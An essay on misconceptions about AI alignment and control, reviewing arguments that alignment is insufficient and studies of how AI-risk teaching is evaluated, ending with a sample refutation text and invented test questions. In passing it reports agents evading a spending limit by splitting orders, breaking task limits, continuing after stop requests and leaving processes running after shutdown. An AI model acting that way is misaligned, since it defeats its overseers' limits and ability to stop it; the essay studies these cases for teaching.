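Suppose the governor of a province has an AI agent that is perfectly aligned with him. It does what he means, asks when it is unsure, hides nothing from him and stops as soon as he tells it to. He has it write every local journalist a threatening letter that draws on what the agent has found out about their debts and family.

Next, he puts the agent in charge of the permits office, where 300 people used to work. Some of them had refused to deny permits to his opponents, but now nobody in the office can refuse him. The 300 also need new jobs. The province has suffered from misuse, a concentration of power and job losses, even though alignment never failed.

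A careless governor can do harm without meaning to. If he tells the agent to clear a backlog of benefit claims by Friday, it may warn him that a plan to reject every incomplete form will hurt people who are too ill to collect their documents. If he approves the plan without reading the warning, those people will be hurt even though the agent did everything an aligned agent should.

The belief that solving alignment would make AI safe is therefore a misconception if alignment means doing what designers or users intend. If it means serving human values, the agent would refuse to write the letters, but someone would have to decide which values it should serve. Developers already train models to refuse some harmful requests, which partly protects against a user like the governor but not against a developer with similar ambitions.

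Franzen is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill others than of AI that kills everyone. Better alignment would not address this danger and might increase it, because it would give those people a more dependable tool. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, has a similar worry about work. He thinks the unreliability of today's agents protects people from an AI takeover for now. He expects most ways of making AI reliable to involve rebuilding human work around it, which worries him more than an AI rebellion does.

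### Neither solvable nor sufficient

Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026) goes further. It makes three claims of unequal strength: that alignment is poorly defined, that nobody can solve it, and that solving it would not prevent severe harm.

He points out that an AI might be aligned with people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, which often conflict and which AI itself may change. He also warns against calling a system misaligned just because harm followed. If an AI had invented the transformer in 2000, and transformers later did great damage, it would be odd to conclude that the AI had been misaligned. He recommends fixing the intended target in advance and judging the system by that. This is good advice, but it also makes much of the concept he criticises usable. The hospital manager, for example, required her signature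 on large orders before the agent began splitting them, so there is little doubt that the agent defeated her intention.

Großmann's case that alignment is unsolvable draws on results about the limits of computation. No general procedure can decide, for every sufficiently expressive program, whether it has a given property, and for some neural networks even simple properties are very hard to check in the worst case. He grants that particular systems may still be easy to check and that people can solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions. His evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the one in his title, namely that nobody can guarantee alignment in every situation.

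He replies that rare failures add up. An agent that fails once in a million tasks and does ten million tasks a day will fail about ten times a day. These failures matter a great deal if one can spread or do permanent damage, and much less if somebody can correct it the next morning.

The claim that alignment is insufficient is the strongest of the three. Großmann imagines a small hacking group that faces an unfamiliar computer system and would normally give up. When asked, an aligned AI explains how the system is built, interprets some logs and adapts some code. Each request is acceptable by itself, but together the AI's answers make the attack possible. The case is invented, but one coherent counterexample is enough to refute the claim that alignment guarantees safety.

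His evidence about groups of agents is less conclusive. In one study he cites, teams of AI agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He concedes that none of the group studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The studies show that safety training can fail to carry over to a group, but not what perfectly aligned agents would do together.

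Großmann wants society to spend more now on monitoring AI's effects, holding its owners accountable and making institutions more resilient. Someone who expects researchers to solve alignment could agree with all of this. Großmann also says that alignment research has value, and even an honest governor needs an agent that does what he intends.

### Alignment as a lost cause

A student who read only Großmann's title might decide that there was no point in trying. One teacher, preparing to give an AI safety course for the fourth time, warned that students may come to see misaligned AI as inevitable if a course presents the problem as too complex and the time as too short. To counter this, the teacher emphasises the work people are doing on alignment and governance and shows students how they could join in. The teacher was also adding a discussion of a pause in AI development.

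The warning is mostly a prediction, because the teacher says few of the problems on the list have come up in the course so far. The remedy may help students who feel discouraged, but it doesn't address the faulty inference, since a student can learn that many people are working on a problem and still be sure those people will fail. Teachers could also ask students which of Carlsmith's six premises they doubt most, and what would make it false. The discussion of a pause already does part of this, because it treats building such systems as something people could decide not to do.

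## What teaching changes

Nobody seems to have tested whether discussing Carlsmith's premises, or any other kind of teaching, corrects students' misconceptions about control. Researchers who studied talks, readings and classes on AI risk mostly asked people how worried they were. A few asked whether people liked the material or what they did afterwards. Students had to explain an AI system's behaviour in their own words in only one of the studies below, and the question was not about control.

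Students' understanding, concern, satisfaction and career plans can change independently. A student might finish a course able to explain why an off switch can fail, but less worried about AI than before because she also learned how reliably most current models stop when asked. She might have found the readings dull and still plan to work in insurance. A researcher who measured her concern, satisfaction or career plans instead of her understanding would conclude that the course had failed.

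### Readings assigned by chance

When people are randomly assigned what to read, the groups should be alike on average at the start, so a later difference probably comes from the reading. The online experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, who registered their hypotheses in advance, are the best of this kind. Headlines about existential risk led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but none of the 19 outcomes tested whether people knew why an AI might become dangerous. Someone who gave a higher rating could still believe the danger comes from robots that hate people.

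Alexander (2016), in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, tested longer texts by asking readers of his blog to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their date of birth. Four essays were about the risk from AI. The fifth, a placebo, was about whether people live in a simulation. Average concern about AI risk rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and people who had read about AI ended up more concerned than those who had read the placebo. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

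About a third of the 3,627 people who took the first survey did not take the second. One reader suggested that participants might have agreed out of politeness, since they could tell what most of the essays were meant to make them think, and that the result might not hold for a less popular writer. Alexander also asked how likely a superintelligent AI was to "turn hostile to humanity", and the average answer rose from 6.4 to 6.8. A reader who had learned that an AI could do great harm without hostility might reasonably have given a lower number.

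Ratings of arguments are even harder to interpret. The research group AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similar, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

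One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, whose claim was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People still rated it the third most compelling reason to think AI might threaten humanity, though they may have meant that it was a good argument about music. The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates, perhaps because people learned from it that experts put the risk at around 5%, which was lower than many of their own figures. Those people may have understood the text correctly and become less worried as a result.

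The first of these polls also listed counterarguments under each argument. Of its 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. When the organisers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The samples were small, but a teacher who judges a course by how concerned its students become would have a reason to leave out the counterarguments.

Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four short texts on AI risk. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned. But there was no placebo text, the survey asked people directly how the reading had changed their concern, and 20 of the 100 were his friends and relatives. The text that explains the most about control, on instrumental convergence and faulty goals, raised concern least, and a story about people gradually losing control raised it most, although the differences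 between texts could easily be due to chance.

That text also makes an error of its own when it says that AI systems interpret goals literally and do not understand their spirit, which is a poor description of current language models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face understood the limits of their task and broke them anyway. A reader could finish the text more concerned and with a new misconception.

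Field, who also assigned readings at random, found no clear effect on the beliefs of AI researchers.

### Before and after a talk or a class

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He talked for 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections. Soares also took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after the event and matched the answers of 89. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and newcomers changed their estimates the most.

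| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were really updating their beliefs. Hearing a skilled advocate on an unfamiliar subject could equally have made them more confident. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because it had no questions asking people to explain the argument or an objection to it.

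The study had no comparison group and no follow-up, and one of its authors was the speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience chose to attend and may have felt pressure to report higher estimates after the talk. Only 4 of the 89 were undergraduates. The estimate is a forecast, so neither the people who raised it nor the two experts who lowered it had necessarily corrected a mistake.

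In spring 2011, Geoff Anders spent three sessions with each of two undergraduate classes trying to persuade them that artificial general intelligence would soon kill everyone (*AGI threat persuasion study*, 2011). After the sessions, students expected such an AI to have a larger and worse impact than before.

One of Anders's exercises was good teaching, whatever its purpose. He had students plan how a machine would become the best possible chess player. They began with studying the rules and calculating moves, and he objected that a thunderstorm might cut off the power. Somebody proposed a backup generator, and he asked what the machine would do if people didn't want to install one. Students discovered for themselves why a machine whose only goal is chess might need electricity and people's cooperation. That is the core of instrumental convergence, though a class would have to repeat the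 exercise with other goals to see the same needs recur.

The survey measured how much students agreed with a conclusion, not whether they had grasped this point, and the argument for that conclusion had a gap. Anders argued that an AI with almost any goal would be catastrophic, and concluded that a catastrophe was coming. In the discussion of *Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness*, one reader pointed out that the same reasoning would prove that books are gibberish, since almost any string of characters is. The reader thought that some argument could fill the gap, but that Anders had not given it. Another objection was that a randomly chosen computer program reveals very little about real programs, because people select those. Developers don't pick an AI's goals at random either. A student who noticed the gap might have ended the week less worried than her classmates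 and with a better understanding of the argument.

### Training a small language model

*Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026) measured something closer to understanding. Its 162 participants were taking a compulsory first-year computing course at a Finnish university. The course had not yet covered machine learning or language models. The paper does not report the participants' ages.

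Students first answered two open questions about how and why language models sometimes produce text that is incorrect, implausible or nonsensical. For homework, they used a program called the Little Language Machine, which trains a very small language model in a web browser. They chose a collection of text, such as children's stories or Shakespeare, and a model with up to a few million parameters. The model produced random characters at first, but within minutes it was writing more or less coherent text. Students changed the data and the settings, and wrote a short reflection on why the model's behaviour had changed. Then they answered the same two questions again.

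Pope and Tedre grouped the answers into eight kinds of explanation. Some students blamed the training data or the way models predict text. Others blamed the user's prompt, a failed web search, a bad translation from English to Finnish, or the machine's lack of human intelligence. Explanations based on training data rose from 20 to 62, or from 13% of students to 38%. Mentions of misconceptions such as failed searches and bad translations fell from 37 to 10.

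This is an encouraging result for one piece of homework, but most of the class still gave some other explanation after the exercise. The study had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from answering the same question twice, or from having just written a reflection on training. Students took the second test at the end of a one-week sequence, and nobody checked what they remembered at the end of term.

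Pope and Tedre describe a move away from human-like explanations towards technical ones. However, the drop from 37 to 10 is in beliefs about searching and translating, which don't treat the model as a person. Blaming a failed search for a bad answer is not always wrong, either, because many chatbots search the web and a poor search can spoil an answer, even though the model itself is not a search engine.

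Some of the new explanations may fit the toy model better than a commercial one. Students often wrote that the training data were too small or the training too short. That is why a tiny model trained on a few stories writes nonsense, but a leading chatbot that invents a reference has already trained on an enormous amount of text. The students may have applied what they correctly learned about the toy model to all models.

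There is good reason to hope that the exercise would also help with beliefs about control, because students see behaviour come from data without anyone writing it line by line. People miss this when they assume that an AI has only the goals its programmers gave it. But the small model can't send an email, pursue a target over several days or interfere with its own shutdown. Its mistakes are failures of ability, whereas the hospital's purchasing agent was able to obey the spending limit and worked around it.

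The exercise could even strengthen a misconception about control. A student who stops thinking of a chatbot as a person and starts thinking of it as statistics may conclude that it cannot resist anything. Many students in the earlier account of classes on AI risk reasoned similarly about ChatGPT.

A teacher could find out with little effort which effect is stronger by adding a question about shutdown to both tests and having a randomly chosen half of the class do the homework a week later than the rest. If everyone took the second test before the late group began the homework, that group's results would show how much answers change without it.

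### Ethics teaching and public courses

Computing departments often add a short ethics module to an existing course instead of creating a new one. Teams led by Diane Horton at the University of Toronto and Matthew Kopec at Northeastern University have evaluated such modules and found encouraging results for students' attitudes towards ethical questions and their confidence in dealing with them. But a student can become more confident in dealing with ethical questions and still believe that anyone can always switch off a misbehaving AI.

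*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes a classroom exercise in which 38 students filled in one of three forms that organisations use to examine the possible harms of an AI system. Before and after the exercise, they rated how excited and how concerned they were about potential uses of generative AI. Half of them changed their rating of concern, and 15 became more concerned. Only nine changed their rating of excitement, and seven of those became less excited. All the students completed a form, so there was no comparison group. The forms also ask people to look for harms, so the students were likely to find some.

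*We Are AI* (2025) reports on a course in responsible AI for members of the public. Participants rated their own understanding out of ten before and after the course. The average rose from 4.08 to 6.33 in summer 2023, when 12 people completed both surveys, and from 4.19 to 5.89 that autumn, when 18 did. After the course, most still called their understanding of algorithms fuzzy or moderate. Self-ratings can't replace a test, because people who overrate their knowledge at the start can learn a lot and still give themselves a lower mark at the end.

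### Satisfaction and careers

The end-of-course questionnaires at Harvard and in *Beyond Prompting* measured satisfaction and self-rated achievement, without a test beforehand. *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* describes a pilot study in which Vael Gates asked 28 AI researchers about introductory readings. They preferred technical pieces by other machine-learning researchers and disliked philosophical or speculative ones. Their favourite was a series of blog posts by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. Readers of the study pointed out that the series contains little about alignment or existential risk, and the researchers may have liked it because they found little in it to disagree with.

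*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) measured success as campaigners do, by testing on 1,063 people which messages could mobilise the public to demand regulation. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The finding may be useful to a campaign, but a teacher who followed it would drop shutdown from the course and talk about unemployment. Students might then care more about AI policy without learning more about control.

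Conversations may have more effect than readings. In early 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers and presented them with the main arguments about alignment and shutdown. Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023, *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*). These are large percentages for a single conversation, and nearly everyone replied to the follow-up.

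But *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* shows that Gates asked only a yes-or-no question about whether there had been an effect. Someone who found the arguments weak and stopped worrying could truthfully have answered yes. During the interviews, many researchers objected that designers would not give an AI an objective that created such problems, or that human oversight would prevent them. Asking about those two objections again six months later would have shown much more about whether anyone's understanding had changed.

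Evidence on careers is weaker still, even where careers are the main purpose. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters reports that none of the 17 AI safety training programmes she examined had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Only two had published the response rate for the survey behind their claims. In one leading programme, 30% of former participants said they would have taken part without being paid, and people that keen might well have entered the field without the programme.

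Thomas-Walters proposes a better test that doesn't involve turning anyone away at random. Oversubscribed programmes score their applicants and admit those above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below it are probably very similar, so a programme could compare what the two groups are doing 18 months later. Most programmes are too small to do this alone and would have to pool their data. An oversubscribed university course could also contribute if its staff had scored the applications and could lawfully use the scores. Even a perfect study of this kind would measure careers, so it wouldn't show whether graduates still held misconceptions, such as the belief that instrumental convergence proves catastrophe.

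### Refutation teaching

Science teachers have a well-tested method for correcting wrong beliefs, called refutation. The teacher states the wrong belief, says that it is wrong, explains why it fails and gives a replacement. For example, many people believe that summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the Sun. A teacher can state this belief, say that it is wrong, and point out that the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January and that Australia has summer while Europe has winter. The teacher can then explain that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere gets more direct sunlight for part of the year.

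An ordinary textbook would explain that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons, without mentioning the mistaken belief that its distance from the sun does. A student can learn the correct explanation for an exam and still believe the mistaken one, because nothing has made her notice that they conflict. A refutation presents both explanations together so that she can see the conflict.

A 2022 meta-analysis by Noah Schroeder and Aurelia Kucera combined 44 comparisons covering 3,869 learners. Learners who read refutations scored about 0.41 standard deviations higher than those who read other texts. If scores follow a bell curve, the average refutation reader would score higher than about 66% of the comparison group. That is a useful gain from rewriting a page, though many readers would still hold the old belief.

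The method may work less well for beliefs about AI. The cause of the seasons is settled, and few people mind being wrong about it. Beliefs about AI are often part of a person's politics or career plans, and the evidence changes every few months. Refutation is also easy to misuse on contested views. A teacher can refute "an AI does only what its programmers wrote" but not "catastrophe is unlikely", because there is no settled view to replace the second belief.

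Here is how a refutation about shutdown might read:

People cannot always stop a misbehaving AI system by switching it off. Many believe they can, because ordinary programs stop when we close them and most AI systems stop when told to. But a switch helps only if somebody notices the problem in time and has the authority to act. Even then, switching off an agent may not stop what it has started. If an AI agent in a sales office has set up a separate program that emails discount offers every night, closing the agent's account will not stop the emails. An agent may also carry on after a request to stop. In one set of tests, most models complied nearly every time, but some continued because their work was unfinished. An agent can do this without fearing being switched off, simply because it cannot finish its work once it is off. An off switch is one safeguard among several, and it works best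 when people also watch what the agent does, limit what it can reach and decide in advance who may stop it. None of this shows that an AI catastrophe is likely, and informed people disagree about that.

The first paragraph states what is true in the belief that shutdown always works, so a student who knows that closing a program usually works can build on that knowledge. The nightly emails show how a switch can fail without any resistance from the agent, so a student who doubts that AI can have goals still has a reason to change her mind. Without the last two sentences, a student might conclude that shutdown never works.

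Nobody seems to have tested a refutation like this one. A fair trial would give half the students this text and the other half a text of the same length with the same facts but no mention of the misconception. A month later, both groups would answer questions about a system they hadn't read about, such as an agent that schedules deliveries. The researcher would need about 95 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.41 standard deviations. The Harvard and Japanese courses were both much smaller, so the trial would need several universities or a large introductory course.

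### Two questions for a test

Any such trial needs questions that measure understanding without rewarding agreement, and opinion surveys are not designed to do that. The two questions below are invented examples, and each has an ungraded part for the student's own opinion.

**Question 1.** A delivery company tells an AI agent to keep late deliveries below 2% this month. The agent has no instructions about staying switched on. Some researchers think an agent like this might try to avoid being shut down. Which sentence best states their reason?

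- A. A sufficiently intelligent agent becomes conscious and fears death.
- B. The agent can do nothing about late deliveries while it is off.
- C. A programmer must have secretly told the agent to protect itself.
- D. Every capable agent resists shutdown, whatever its goal and training.

*Not marked: How likely do you think it is that a delivery agent in use today would do this?*

The answer is B. Each of the other options matches a particular mistake, so the teacher can see what a student has misunderstood. A student who chooses A thinks the danger depends on feelings, one who chooses C thinks programmers write in every goal, and one who chooses D thinks a tendency always holds. A student who thinks the researchers are wrong can still choose B, because the question asks for the researchers' reason, not whether the student agrees with it.

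**Question 2.** In a laboratory test, an AI agent received 100 requests to shut down and ignored two of them. Ana says, "So people are going to lose control of AI." Ben says, "It stopped 98 times, so people can always turn AI off." Explain whether each conclusion follows. Then name one further finding that would strengthen Ana's case and one that would strengthen Ben's.

*Not marked: Whose overall view of AI is closer to your own?*

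Neither conclusion follows. For full marks, a student might write that Ana generalizes from one agent in one test to the whole future of AI, without showing that such agents could do serious harm or that nobody could stop them another way. Ben also generalizes too far, but to the opposite conclusion. In addition, all 98 of his successes began with someone making a request, so they don't show whether people would notice a problem. Ana's case would be stronger if the agent had disabled its switch, and Ben's if the two failures came from an ambiguous instruction and disappeared when the researchers reworded it.

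A teacher can compare students' scores with their unmarked answers about their opinions. If a course raises concern while scores stay flat, it has persuaded students without teaching them much. If scores rise and opinions shift in both directions, students have probably understood the arguments and drawn their own conclusions. The test would need several multiple-choice questions on each misconception, since a student who guesses has a 25% chance of getting any one right. Ideally, the questions would cover cases students haven't seen in class.

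### The charge of advocacy

People who teach about AI control tend to be worried about it, so a sceptic may suspect that they correct misconceptions to recruit students to their cause. Some of the studies described here justify that suspicion. Anders wrote that he had used "a variety of rational and non-rational methods of persuasion". He played clips from *Terminator 2*, chose material that students would find unsettling, and tried to appear neutral throughout. One critic of the study remarked that a competent professor who believed in almost any threat could probably make students more afraid of it if he could require them to attend. Anders answered that he had been testing a method of persuasion, not how students would respond to an unbiased presentation.

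That defence is fair for his experiment but would be a poor one for a course, which has to judge students by something other than how far they have moved towards the teacher's opinion. The best safeguard is to write tests on which a well-informed sceptic can score full marks. Thorstad, for example, would easily answer both questions above correctly. A student who chooses D because they are certain that AI will kill everyone would lose a mark.

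Before using a test, teachers can check whether it penalizes opinions by asking two colleagues, one who thinks the danger is exaggerated and one who thinks it is grave, to answer every question as well as they can. If either loses marks for an opinion, the question needs rewriting. The same colleagues could review the refutations, because a teacher who refuted only reassuring mistakes would bias the course even if each refutation were accurate. Both "We can always switch it off" and "instrumental convergence proves that we are doomed" deserve an answer.

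A course that gives sceptical students full marks is still not neutral, because spending a week on shutdown implies that the topic deserves a week. A sceptical lecturer might prefer to spend that week on privacy or bias. She can object to the timetable and still expect her students to know the argument about shutdown, just as an atheist who teaches the history of religion expects students to know what Calvinists meant by predestination.
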